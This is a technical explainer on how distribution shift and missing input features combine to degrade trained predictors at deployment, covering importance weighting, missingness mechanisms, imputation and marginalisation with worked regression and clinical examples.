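# Distribution shift and missing input features: why trained predictors fail at deployment and how to handle both

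## What are distribution shift and missing features, and how do they meet at deployment?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it receives in use. A missing feature is one of the predictor's inputs that a given record lacks. Statisticians have remedies for each, but the two often occur together when a predictor is used in another hospital, region or year, and a remedy for one may assume that the other is absent.

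*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives an example from vaccination records. A regional healthcare provider's electronic records tagged only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while public health data put the share of the region's adults with at least one dose between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients probably got the vaccine elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and it was never entered in the provider's records. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share of patients tagged as vaccinated would jump even though nobody's health had changed.

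In a hypothetical example, 80 of every 100 patients are vaccinated, the record tags a random 40 of those 80, and severe illness develops in 2% of vaccinated and 8% of unvaccinated patients. The untagged group then has 40 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated patients, so its rate of severe illness is (40 × 2% + 20 × 8%) / 60 = 4%. A predictor trained on these records will output 4% for an untagged patient. Once the new form is in use, the record tags 76 of the 80. The untagged group shrinks to 4 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated patients, and its rate rises to 7%, but the old predictor still outputs 4%.

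### Kinds of distribution shift

The source is the distribution a model is trained on, and the target is the distribution it encounters at deployment. The joint distribution of the inputs $x$ and the label $y$, the quantity to predict, factors as both $p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$ and $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) classify the simple shifts by which factor changes.

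Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. One example is a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square mostly meets people who live in the centre, and most of them answer yes. The sample has too few residents of the outskirts, but a resident of any given district would give the same answer wherever the interviewer stood.

Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$. For example, a new maintenance policy may make machine faults rarer without changing the sensor readings a faulty machine produces. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. For example, if a hospital starts to count more kinds of events as "complications", a patient with the same age and symptoms can get a different label than before. Correcting for concept shift requires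 some labelled target records, because learning how $y$ depends on $x$ requires observing both for the same records.

The vaccination records fit none of these. If $x$ is the tag, the new form changes $p(x)$, but it also changes $p(y \mid x)$, since the rate among untagged patients rose from 4% to 7%. The records don't fit label shift either, because the form raises the share of tagged patients among the severely ill.

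### Importance weighting, and when a model needs it

A modeller wants low risk on the target, where risk means expected prediction error, for instance the mean squared error $E_T[(h(x)-y)^2]$ of a predictor $h$. The labelled records come from the source. Importance weighting bridges the gap by multiplying each source record's error by the ratio of target to source density:

$$E_T\big[(h(x)-y)^2\big] = E_S\left[\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}\,(h(x)-y)^2\right] = E_S\big[w(x)\,(h(x)-y)^2\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

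The first equality only rewrites the average. The second uses covariate shift, because $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in the numerator and denominator and cancels. Computing $w$ therefore requires inputs from both distributions but no target labels.

In the city example, with invented figures, the interviewer's sample is 80% centre and 20% outskirts, while the population is split evenly between the two. Each answer from the centre gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each answer from the outskirts gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 90% of people in the centre and 30% of people in the outskirts say yes, the raw sample gives 78% and the weighted sample gives 60%, which is the true figure for the population.

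Weighting the source records can fail in two ways. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, point out that the source density must be nonzero wherever the target has records; if the interviewer never sampled a district, weighting the other records can't make up for it. Even with full coverage, the weights may vary widely. Kouw and Loog give an example in which the source is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the target is normal with the same mean, and the weights have infinite variance once the target variance exceeds 2. In practice, one record then tends to get a very large weight, and the fitted model nearly ignores the others.

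Often a model does not need the weights. A model class is well specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and label, and misspecified otherwise. In a well-specified class, under the usual likelihood-based loss, a single member has the lowest expected loss at every input, so which member is best does not depend on how often each input appears. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) calls this property pointwise domination. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves the stronger result that, for a large set of such problems, ordinary maximum likelihood on source data alone finds the best target predictor, and no other algorithm has a better worst-case rate. Weighted maximum likelihood needs more data to do as well.

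Covariate shift still increases the number of source records needed in that setting. The loss in the theorem shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to $\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})/n$, where $n$ is the number of source records and $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of source and target (they measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the model's parameters). If the source inputs barely vary in a direction that matters in the target, the trace is large and $n$ has to grow to compensate.

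A misspecified model is more vulnerable to distribution shift because it cannot fit the true function everywhere, and the distribution of training inputs determines where it fits best. Wen and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to a cubic curve for inputs between −1.5 and 2.5. No line fits the curve well over the whole interval, but one fits reasonably well between −0.5 and 0.5. If the training inputs cover the whole interval and the target inputs are concentrated in the shorter one, the unweighted line fits poorly where the target inputs lie, and weighting can improve the fit considerably. However, weighting doesn't help every misspecified model. Wen and colleagues also describe a curve that stays close to its best straight line everywhere, and a function that is straight except at one point. Weighting makes little difference in either case, unless the target inputs in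 the second are concentrated at that point.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that flexible modern models escape the problem only to the extent that they are well specified. The paper studies kernel ridge regression, which covers linear, heavily over-parameterised and nonparametric models, depending on the kernel. With enough data, the fitted function converges to the closest approximation to the truth that the model class allows, but which approximation is closest depends on the weights. Without weights, it is the closest under the source inputs. A more flexible class can approximate the truth better, so the weighted and unweighted fits differ less.

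All these results assume that $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed for the inputs the model receives. Losing an input can break that assumption, as it did with the vaccination tag.

### The mask, and why values go missing

For a given record, $x_o$ denotes the features observed at prediction time and $x_m$ denotes the missing ones. The mask is a vector with 1 for each observed feature and 0 for each missing feature. Zhou and colleagues model the stored record as the true record multiplied entry by entry by its mask, so every missing value becomes zero. A missing-data indicator is a recorded flag that distinguishes these zeros from true zeros. The coding varies between papers. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, use 1 for a missing value, so the mask is one minus their indicator.

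Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms that cause missing data, and the simulated set of sore-throat patients in *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026) includes a version of each. Nine of the set's twelve fields can be missing; age, duration of illness and cough are always present.

- Values are missing completely at random if the mask is independent of all the inputs and of the label. In the simulation, every eligible field disappears with the same probability whoever the patient is.
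- Values are missing at random if, given what the record does show, the mask does not depend on the hidden values. Here the chance of a gap varies with age, duration and cough only.
- Values are missing not at random in all other cases. The simulation makes a positive finding more likely to disappear than a negative one, so the gap depends on the very value it hides.

Each eligible field in the simulated training data has a 10% chance of being missing, and the stress tests raise that rate to 30%. This is a missingness shift, also called mask distribution shift, in which the rule or rate by which values go missing differs between source and target. Zhou and colleagues define the pure form as one where only the missingness mechanism changes and the joint distribution of true inputs and labels stays the same. The vaccination example fits this definition.

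Zhou and colleagues prove that missingness shift becomes ordinary covariate shift if the mask is added to the inputs as indicators and is either independent of the other variables or dependent only on features that are always observed. In the invented vaccination example, suppose the hospital knows the status of a random half of its patients before the new form and of 95% after it. With a flag for "unknown", the predictor can separate patients with no vaccine, whose rate is 8%, from patients of unknown status, whose rate is the overall average of 3.2%. The form changes the sizes of these groups but not their rates.

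### Four ways to lose a feature at deployment

A feature is systematically absent when it is missing from every target record. *SHIFT* (Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues, 2026) predicts survival in lung squamous cell carcinoma from mutations. Two public cohorts include 197 mutations, but a cohort of 102 patients in the United States lacks many of them because laboratories use different sequencing panels. Online advertisers have a similar problem with people who have no history on a merchant's site. A complete-data predictor, trained on records with every feature present, cannot run directly on records that lack some features. The modeller can estimate each missing value, which is called imputation, or use a reduced predictor, trained only on the features that will be available at deployment.

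Adding the mask to the inputs does not make this a covariate shift that weights can correct. If every source record is complete and every target record has the gap, the two never share a mask, so the source density in the weight is zero wherever the target has records. Some other assumption has to link the populations. *Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* (2026) assumes that the missing features have the same distribution in source and target, given the label and the observed features. According to the paper, this is most plausible when the features are missing because of study design rather than how subjects were selected. A laboratory that runs the same narrow panel on everyone comes fairly close to that case.

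Values can also be missing from individual records, with an indicator marking each gap. Catoire and colleagues give the case of an emergency department that predicts severe brain injury partly from the use of anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to name any medication, so a blank field is itself evidence of injury. Here the mask depends on the outcome, and the reduction to covariate shift no longer applies even though the indicator is observed. A predictor may use the blank as evidence, $p(y \mid x_o, \text{mask})$, or ignore it, $p(y \mid x_o)$. Using it lowers expected loss as long as the missingness pattern holds. But if another hospital took medication lists from pharmacy records, a blank there would have little to do with the patient's condition, and Catoire and colleagues warn that such a distortion can cancel the whole gain. A development team can also cause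 the shift by collecting measurements that nobody will take in routine use. Testing may not expose the error, since missingness can also differ between validation and deployment. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) examines that mismatch.

The vaccination records are a harder case because their missing values are stored as zeros. Zhou and colleagues find the same problem in single-cell RNA sequencing, where the machine reads a tiny fraction of each cell's transcripts, so an expressed gene can have a count of zero. A modeller cannot impute in the usual way because nothing marks which zeros are missing values.

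Finally, the person described may withhold the value. The nearest documented example is a survey respondent who answers no when the truth is yes, which Zhou and colleagues treat as missingness without an indicator. The database records a false zero, as in the vaccination case, but the cause is different and the pattern of missingness is likely to change differently under shift. Clerical gaps change when the clerks' procedure changes, whereas withholding may depend on the true answer or on the outcome, and may also change in response to the predictor itself if people learn that an honest answer counts against them.

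A modeller's options in each case depend largely on the available data. Most often, the modeller has labelled source records and unlabelled target records. Using both to fit a model for the target is called unsupervised domain adaptation.

| Deployment case | Example | Labels | Unlabelled target records | Missing-data indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature systematically absent | Mutations outside the sequencing panel (Yavuz and colleagues) | Source; sometimes target, as in a cohort with known survival | Usually available, with $x_o$ only | Not needed: the gap is the same in every target record |
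| Missing record by record, with indicators | Unreported medication in an emergency department (Catoire and colleagues) | Source | Often available, each with its own gaps | Yes |
| Missing but stored as zeros | Vaccination tags (Zhou and colleagues) | Source | Often available, with true and false zeros mixed | No |
| Withheld by the person described | False "no" in a survey (Zhou and colleagues) | Source | Sometimes, but records from before deployment may not show how people will answer after it | Only if the form records a refusal; none for a false "no" |

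## Why can the two problems together do more harm than either alone?

Suppose covariate shift holds for complete records, so that $p(y \mid x_o, x_m)$ is the same in source and target, but every target record lacks $x_m$. At deployment a predictor can then use only $p(y \mid x_o)$. By the law of total probability, this is an average over the values that the missing features might have:

$$p(y \mid x_o) = \int p(y \mid x_o, x_m)\, p(x_m \mid x_o)\, dx_m .$$

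When features are missing, the best prediction averages $p(y \mid x_o, x_m)$ over $p(x_m \mid x_o)$. Covariate shift fixes the first distribution but allows the second to change, because the missing features can relate differently to the observed ones. If $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ changes, the average usually changes too, and the label no longer depends on the observed features as it did in the training data. The same shift does not alter the right prediction for a complete record, which requires no averaging. If features go missing without any shift, the average stays the same. A predictor that uses only the observed features is then less accurate than one that uses complete data, but it is still the best one for the inputs it has.

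Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, derive this identity for any reduction of the inputs, whether it drops features or compresses them into a learned representation. Their example has two features, each between −1 and 1. The label is 1 whenever the second feature is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A rule that uses the second feature makes no errors in either domain. Without the second feature, the best source rule is to predict 1 when the first feature is negative, which is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. Neither the shift nor the missing feature causes errors by itself, but together they make every target prediction wrong. The first feature has the same distribution in both domains, so this failure can't be detected from unlabelled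 target records.

The two problems can also combine when the source data lacks the feature too. In the model of *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024), neither domain records a certain variable, which could be smoking, and a shift in that variable changes which linear model is best.

### A regression that loses one of its two features

Zhou and colleagues construct a small regression problem in which the lost feature affects both the label and the other feature. With numbers filled in and a distribution shift added, it becomes

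$$X_2 = -3X_1 + e, \qquad Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + \nu,$$

where $X_1$, $e$ and $\nu$ are independent normal variables with mean 0. In the source all three have variance 1. In the target the variance of $e$ is 9 and everything else is the same. The distribution of $Y$ given both features doesn't change, so this is covariate shift.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = e + \nu$. The feature $X_2$ carries information about $Y$ only through $e$, and its $-3X_1$ term is noise. The complete-data predictor also has $X_1$, so it can remove that noise exactly by computing $3X_1 + X_2 = e$. Its only error is then $\nu$, which gives it a risk of 1 in both domains.

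A crude way to handle a missing $X_1$ is to keep the complete-data predictor and enter zero for $X_1$. The prediction is then $X_2$, the error is $3X_1 + \nu$, and the risk is 9 + 1 = 10. In the source, $Y$ has a variance of only 2, so this is five times the risk of always predicting the mean. Zhou and colleagues show that if $Y$ has coefficients $b$ and $c$ on the two features and $X_2 = -(b/c)X_1 + e$, the ratio is $(b^2+1)/(c^2+1)$, which grows without bound as $b$ increases. In their version, the features have the same distribution in both domains, so all of the harm comes from the missing feature.

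A reduced predictor, which uses only $X_2$, does much better in the source. Its best slope is the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, or 1/10 = 0.1, which gives a risk of 1.9. This is only slightly better than predicting the mean, but no predictor using $X_2$ alone can do better there.

In the target, this predictor's error is $0.9e + 0.3X_1 + \nu$, so its risk is 0.81 × 9 + 0.09 + 1 = 8.38. The variance of $X_2$ is now 18 and its covariance with $Y$ is 9, so the best slope is 0.5, which gives a risk of 5.5.

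| Predictor | Risk in source | Risk in target |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data: $3X_1 + X_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Complete-data predictor with $X_1$ set to zero: $X_2$ | 10 | 10 |
| Reduced predictor fitted to the source: $0.1X_2$ | 1.9 | 8.38 |
| Best use of $X_2$ in the target: $0.5X_2$ | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Always predict the mean: 0 | 2 | 10 |

The identity explains why the slope changes. For records with $X_2 = 6$, the average $X_1$ in the source is −1.8, so the right prediction is 3 × (−1.8) + 6 = 0.6. In the target, their average $X_1$ is −1, so the right prediction is 3 × (−1) + 6 = 3. Because $e$ varies more in the target, a high $X_2$ more often comes from a high $e$ and less often from a low $X_1$.

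The modeller can't find the better slope by testing on source records, where a slope of 0.5 has a risk of 3.5 and looks worse than predicting the mean. Importance weighting on $X_2$ does not recover it either. The average of $Y$ given $X_2$ in the source is exactly $0.1X_2$, so the reduced linear model is well specified and the weights leave its slope at 0.1. They also leave its estimated risk at 1.9, since $Y$ has the same spread around the line at every value of $X_2$. A team that used this weighted estimate to forecast target risk would predict 1.9, but the actual risk is 8.38.

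### Lost information and outdated fit

The reduced predictor's risk in the target exceeds that of the complete-data predictor by 7.38. For squared error, this excess splits into two parts. Write $m(x)$ for the mean of $Y$ given the complete record, which is the same in both domains, and $m_S(x_o)$ and $m_T(x_o)$ for the means given only the observed features in source and target. If the reduced predictor is $m_S$, then

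$$R_T(m_S) - R_T(m) = \underbrace{E_T\big[(m(x) - m_T(x_o))^2\big]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{E_T\big[(m_T(x_o) - m_S(x_o))^2\big]}_{\text{outdated fit}} .$$

There is no cross term because $m_T(x_o)$ is the target average of $m(x)$ among records with the same $x_o$. In the example, the lost information adds 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 to the error, and the outdated fit adds 8.38 − 5.5 = 2.88. The second figure is also the squared error in the slope times the variance of $X_2$, or 0.4² × 18. Even perfect adaptation would remove only the outdated fit, which is about two fifths of the excess error. Removing the rest would require measuring $X_1$ or finding another feature that carries the same information.

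The error splits quite differently in Johansson and colleagues' two-feature problem. The sign of the first feature determines the label as well in the target as in the source, but in the opposite direction. No information is lost, so all of the error comes from outdated fit.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for binary classification. The method learns a low-dimensional representation from source labels, estimates the density ratio between source and target in that representation, and fits a weighted predictor. If the representation omits something that matters for the label, the bound on excess target risk includes both the information lost and the difference between the source and target label distributions given the representation. This covers only part of the joint problem, because every input is available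 in the target and the modeller chooses what to discard.

An interaction measure separates the joint effect from the effects of the two problems taken singly. It is the increase in risk from losing the feature in the target minus the increase from losing it in the source:

$$\big[R_T(\text{reduced}) - R_T(\text{complete})\big] - \big[R_S(\text{reduced}) - R_S(\text{complete})\big] = 7.38 - 0.9 = 6.48 .$$

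Suppose a team tests for each problem separately. It deletes $X_1$ from held-out source records and finds that the risk rises from 1 to 1.9. Then it runs the complete-data predictor on a few fully measured target records, where the risk is still 1. If the team adds the two effects, it forecasts a deployment risk of 1.9, which is too low by 6.48.

The outdated fit accounts for only 2.88 of the interaction. The other 3.6 arises because losing $X_1$ raises the lowest achievable squared error by 4.5 in the target, but by only 0.9 in the source. $X_2$ almost determines $X_1$ in the source, where the variance of $X_1$ among records with the same $X_2$ is 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the target. Since $X_1$ has a coefficient of 3, each variance is multiplied by $3^2 = 9$ to give the increase in error.

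How much of this counts as joint harm depends on how error is scaled. The variance of $Y$ rises from 2 in the source to 10 in the target, so there is more variance to predict in the target, whatever the features. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues divide errors by the variance of the label. On that scale, the lost information is 0.45 in both domains, and the interaction falls to 0.288 and consists entirely of outdated fit.

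A shift can also reduce the harm from a missing feature. In any version of this problem, the slope 0.1 has risk $1 + 0.09\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + 0.81\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$. If the variance of $e$ fell to 0.5 in the target, the risk would be 1.495 and the interaction would be −0.405.

A large interaction also doesn't always mean that adaptation will help. If the variances of $X_1$ and $e$ both rose to 9, the risk would be 9.1 and the interaction 7.2, but 0.1 would still be the best slope, so an adaptation method would have nothing to correct.

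### When covariate shift survives the loss of a feature

Johansson and colleagues write that, for general source and target distributions, covariate shift carries over to the reduced inputs only if the reduction is invertible. For a lost feature this would mean that the observed features must determine the missing one exactly, which rarely happens. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that a weaker condition is enough. The observed features are *sufficient* for the complete set if the missing ones add nothing to the prediction once the observed ones are known:

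$$p_S(y \mid x_o, x_m) = p_S(y \mid x_o).$$

His theorem covers all targets that differ from the source by covariate shift on the complete features and are absolutely continuous with respect to the source. Absolute continuity means that any set of feature values with probability zero in the source also has probability zero in the target. Covariate shift holds on the reduced features for all of these targets if and only if the reduced features are sufficient in the source.

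If the observed features are sufficient, then $p(y \mid x_o, x_m)$ has the same value for every $x_m$ that occurs with a given $x_o$ in the source. Absolute continuity rules out any other combinations in the target. The integral in the identity is then an average of a constant, so changing $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ can't alter it.

For the converse, suppose covariate shift still holds on the observed features for every target of this kind. Let $H$ be any set of complete feature values with positive probability in the source, and consider the target formed by keeping only the source records in $H$. This is covariate shift because the selection depends only on the features, so by assumption $p(y \mid x_o)$ is the same among the selected records as in the whole source. Averaging $p_S(y \mid x_o)$ over the records in $H$ therefore gives the correct frequency of the label within $H$. Since this is true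 for every $H$, $p_S(y \mid x_o)$ satisfies the definition of $p_S(y \mid x_o, x_m)$, so the two are equal. Tasche proves the theorem for binary labels, but the argument applies to any event defined by the label and so extends to regression.

The two-feature problem shows why absolute continuity is necessary. In the source, the sign of the first feature determines the label, so that feature alone is enough to predict the label there. The covariate shift assumption still fails when the second feature is lost, because every target record has a combination of signs that never occurs in the source, which absolute continuity would rule out.

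Tasche also gives an example in which the dropped features carry all the information about the label, and the remaining features are independent of both the label and the dropped features. For instance, suppose a disease affects 30% of old patients and 10% of young patients, whatever their blood type, and blood type is unrelated to age. Half the source patients are old, so 20% of them have the disease. In the target, 80% are old and 26% have the disease, but the distribution of blood types is the same. Covariate shift holds for age and blood type together. Without age, a predictor based on blood type will output 20% for everyone, which is six percentage points too low for every blood type in the target.

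Covariate shift can also fail when a feature only loses detail. Tasche replaces a single normally distributed score with a yes/no flag for scores above a threshold. He then estimates the share of positive cases in the target by applying the source's positive rates for flagged and unflagged records to the target's mix of the two. The estimate is wrong at every threshold. The flag cannot be sufficient because it allows only two probabilities of a positive case, while the true probability varies continuously with the score.

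Label shift, by contrast, survives any loss of features. Its fixed quantity is $p(x_o, x_m \mid y)$, and dropping the missing features gives

$$p(x_o \mid y) = \int p(x_o, x_m \mid y)\, dx_m .$$

Everything inside this integral is the same in both domains. The missing and observed features are on the same side of the conditioning bar, so integrating out the missing ones requires no weights that might differ between domains.

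In the example where a new maintenance policy makes machine faults rarer, losing one sensor does not change how the others behave on a faulty machine. Suppose a classifier that uses the remaining sensors flags 80% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones in the source, and 17% of all machines in the target. Solving $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.17$ gives a target share of faulty machines $q$ of 10%, and the modeller can correct the predictions for this new share. Losing a sensor still makes individual predictions less accurate, and Tasche notes that simplifying the features can increase the variance of the estimated share.

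### When the joint harm vanishes

Sufficiency guarantees that covariate shift survives for every target the theorem allows. A modeller usually has one particular target, and Tasche leaves open that covariate shift may survive there without sufficiency. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, gives a general form of Bayes' formula that also covers numerical labels. Applied to a missing feature under covariate shift, with $w(x)$ for the importance weight of a complete record, it gives

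$$m_T(x_o) = \frac{E_S[w(x)\,Y \mid x_o]}{E_S[w(x) \mid x_o]}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_T(x_o) - m_S(x_o) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_S\big(m(x),\, w(x) \mid x_o\big)}{E_S[w(x) \mid x_o]} .$$

The outdated fit is therefore zero if and only if the complete-data prediction is uncorrelated with the weight among source records with the same observed features.

If the observed features are sufficient, $m(x)$ does not vary among those records, so losing $x_m$ does no harm in either domain and the interaction is zero. Discarding features can even help, because a shift in a feature unrelated to the label makes the importance weights more variable without changing the right prediction. Jiao and colleagues show that weighting in a sufficient representation averages out this variation. Under their smoothness conditions, the bound on excess risk shrinks as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ instead of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$.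 Here $n$ is the number of source records used for fitting, $\beta$ measures smoothness, $p$ is the number of inputs and $d$ is the dimension of the representation. With $\beta = 2$, 20 inputs and a four-dimensional representation, the rate improves from $n^{-1/12}$ to $n^{-1/4}$.

Alternatively, $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ may be the same in source and target. The weight then depends only on the observed features, leaving ordinary covariate shift on $x_o$, which importance weighting can handle. This is plausible when all the features used to select records are still available. For example, if an interviewer's position affects only which districts the sample over-represents, and the survey records the district, then the income distribution within each district is the same in the sample and the population. Losing the income question would reduce accuracy somewhat but would not make the reduced predictor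 outdated. The interaction may still be nonzero, because income may matter more in the districts that are common in the target. In the regression example it would be zero, since $X_1$ has the same variance at every value of $X_2$.

In a third case, the changes cancel out. When the variances of $X_1$ and $e$ both rise to 9, the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$ becomes wider but keeps the same mean, so 0.1 remains the best slope. Covariate shift no longer holds for $X_2$ alone, because $Y$ is more spread out around the line, but the best predictor under squared error depends only on the mean.

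*Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* instead assumes that $p(x_m \mid y, x_o)$ stays fixed, which does not guarantee any of this. The joint distribution of the label and the observed features can still change, and $p(y \mid x_o)$ can change with it. The regression example violates this assumption as well, since the variance of $X_1$ given $X_2$ and $Y$ is 1/19 in the source and 1/11 in the target. The paper warns that the assumption can fail when the recorded features omit or coarsen variables related to the missing ones.

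Target records that lack $x_m$ cannot show directly whether $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ has changed. Sufficiency is easier to check because the source has complete records. If the best reduced predictor has the same source risk as the best complete-data predictor, the missing features do not improve the prediction of the mean. But a small difference in source risk does not guarantee a small difference in target risk. Suppose the features have the same sign in 1% of source records and 99% of target records in the two-feature problem. Dropping the second feature then raises the error rate from 0 to 1% in the source and from 0 to 99% in the target.

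## Why is it not enough to fill in the missing values or drop the feature?

The usual remedies for a missing feature are to fill in a value, flag the gap, delete incomplete records, or train without the feature. Each is right under some conditions. But all except the crudest use source records to learn how to compensate for the missing value, and what they learn can be wrong after a shift.

### Filling in a value

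In the regression example, the complete-data predictor is $3X_1 + X_2$. If a team replaces $X_1$ with a value $\hat X_1$ computed from $X_2$, the prediction error is $3(X_1 - \hat X_1) + \nu$, and the risk is

$$1 + 9\,E\big[(X_1 - \hat X_1)^2\big].$$

The simplest value to fill in is zero or the feature's mean, which are the same here. The squared error of the filled value is then 1 in both domains, which gives the risk of 10 found earlier.

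Conditional-mean imputation instead predicts the missing feature from the observed ones. In the source, the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is −3 and the variance of $X_2$ is 10, so the regression gives $\hat X_1 = -0.3X_2$. Inserting this into the complete-data predictor gives

$$3(-0.3X_2) + X_2 = 0.1X_2,$$

which is exactly the reduced predictor. The two coincide whenever the complete-data predictor is linear in the missing features, because inserting the mean of $x_m$ then gives the same result as averaging the predictions over $p(x_m \mid x_o)$.

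In the target, the covariance is still −3 but the variance of $X_2$ is 18. The imputation coefficient should therefore be −1/6, which would give $3(-\tfrac{1}{6}X_2) + X_2 = 0.5X_2$. No target record contains $X_1$, so the team can't estimate this coefficient and keeps −0.3. Both remedies therefore apply the same outdated slope to the target, and their predictions agree.

Multiple imputation draws several values from the estimated distribution of the missing feature given the observed ones. At deployment, the modeller runs the predictor on each draw and averages the predictions. In the source, the draws have mean $-0.3X_2$ and variance 0.1, so averaging the predictions over many draws gives $0.1X_2$ again. With $K$ draws, the remaining randomness adds $0.9/K$ to the risk.

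| Value used for $X_1$ | Its squared error in source | Its squared error in target | Risk in source | Risk in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Source conditional mean, $-0.3X_2$ | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.9 | 8.38 |
| One random draw from the source distribution | 0.2 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 9.28 |
| Average of five such draws | 0.12 | 0.84 | 2.08 | 8.56 |
| Target conditional mean, $-X_2/6$ | 0.28 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

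Statisticians value multiple imputation partly because the spread of the draws reflects uncertainty about the missing value. But that spread also comes from the source, and it implies an expected squared error of 1.9 for the prediction, when the actual figure in the target is 8.38.

### Inserting a mean and averaging predictions

With a nonlinear predictor, replacing a missing value with its conditional mean can give the wrong prediction even without a shift. In an invented example, half of the patients with the same observed features have a blood sugar of 3 mmol/L and half have 9. A complication develops in 10% of patients at either value, but in only 1% of patients at 6. The mean is 6, so conditional-mean imputation gives a predicted risk of 1%. Averaging the predictions at 3 and 9 gives 10%, which is the correct risk for a patient in this group whose blood sugar is unknown.

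Catoire and colleagues call the averaging approach marginalisation. It requires a model of the outcome given all features and a model of the missing features given the observed ones. The modeller then integrates over the missing features, by simulation if necessary. Multiple imputation approximates this integral.

Marginalisation can also fail under distribution shift. Suppose that at a second hospital every patient with these observed features has a blood sugar of 6. The conditional mean has not changed, so the imputer is still accurate on average. But the right prediction has fallen from 10% to 1%, and averaging over the first hospital's distribution still gives 10%. This happens because the predictor is nonlinear, so its average depends on the spread of $x_m$ given $x_o$ as well as the mean. A linear predictor would only need the mean to stay fixed.

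Another option is to fill the gaps first and then train the predictor on the filled records. The main theoretical result on this procedure is in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021). As Catoire and colleagues report it, almost any deterministic way of filling gaps, including with zero or the mean, leads to the best achievable predictions under every missingness mechanism, if the model trained afterwards is flexible enough and has enough data. *Nonparametric Classification with Missing Data* (Sell, Berrett and Cannings, 2024) cites an earlier result by Josse and colleagues that filling with a constant can give consistent classification in certain settings.

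Catoire and colleagues explain this result by noting that almost all ways of filling gaps put records with different patterns of gaps in different parts of the input space. For example, if zero replaces every missing blood sugar reading, a decision tree can separate the zeros from the real readings and learn the 10% rate for them directly. The filled value doesn't have to be a good estimate because it marks the gap.

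But the theorem assumes that the model is used on the same distribution as its training data. If blood sugar is present in every source record and absent from every target record, no training record has a blood sugar of zero, so the model's output for that value is arbitrary. If some source records do lack blood sugar, the model learns the source value of $p(y \mid x_o, \text{mask})$, and its prediction at the second hospital is still 10%.

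The model also has to be flexible. Suppose $X_1$ is missing completely at random from half the source records in the regression example. If the gaps are filled with zeros, the best single linear model is about $0.55X_1 + 0.18X_2$, with a risk of 1.82. Separate models for complete and incomplete records would have an average risk of 1.45. The single model does worse even on complete records, where its risk is 1.67 instead of 1, because it uses the same slope for $X_2$ in both groups. Adding a missing-data indicator as an extra term doesn't help, because it only shifts the prediction by a constant, and the slope of $X_2$ has to depend on the indicator.

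### Deleting or imputing incomplete training records

Complete-case analysis, which deletes every incomplete record, avoids imputation but changes the population the model learns from. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients have a brain injury, and 30% of the injured and 90% of the others can name their medications. Injured patients then make up 30 of the 840 complete records (3.6%), but 70 of the 160 patients who can't answer (44%).

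A model trained on the complete records predicts a risk of 3.6% on average, which is right for patients who can answer. Catoire and colleagues show more generally that deleting incomplete records gives consistent predictions for complete records under any missingness mechanism, provided that records at deployment are complete for the same reasons as in training. If the hospital starts taking medication lists from pharmacies, every record is complete and the true rate is 10%, but the model still predicts 3.6% on average.

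Deleting incomplete records can also leave no data at all. Sell and colleagues describe a training set with four features in which every record has either features 1, 2 and 3 or features 1 and 4, as might happen after two databases are merged. Their classifier splits the relation between features and label into parts that each use a subset of the features, and fits each part on every record that contains that subset. It can therefore approach the lowest possible error without any complete records, as long as the label doesn't depend on interactions among features that never appear together. The analysis covers only values missing from the training data, and assumes that new records are complete and come from the same population.

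Imputing the missing training values keeps all the records, but random imputation can distort the fitted model. Suppose again that half the source values of $X_1$ are missing completely at random. Filling each gap with $-0.3X_2$ recovers the complete-data predictor $3X_1 + X_2$, given enough data. If each gap is filled with a random draw around $-0.3X_2$ instead, the drawn values carry no information about $Y$ beyond what $X_2$ provides, so the coefficient on $X_1$ falls by half and the fitted model becomes $1.5X_1 + 0.55X_2$. On complete records, this model's risk is 1.225 in the source and 2.845 in the target. The correct model has a risk of 1 in both, so the shift is harmful here only because of the imputation method.

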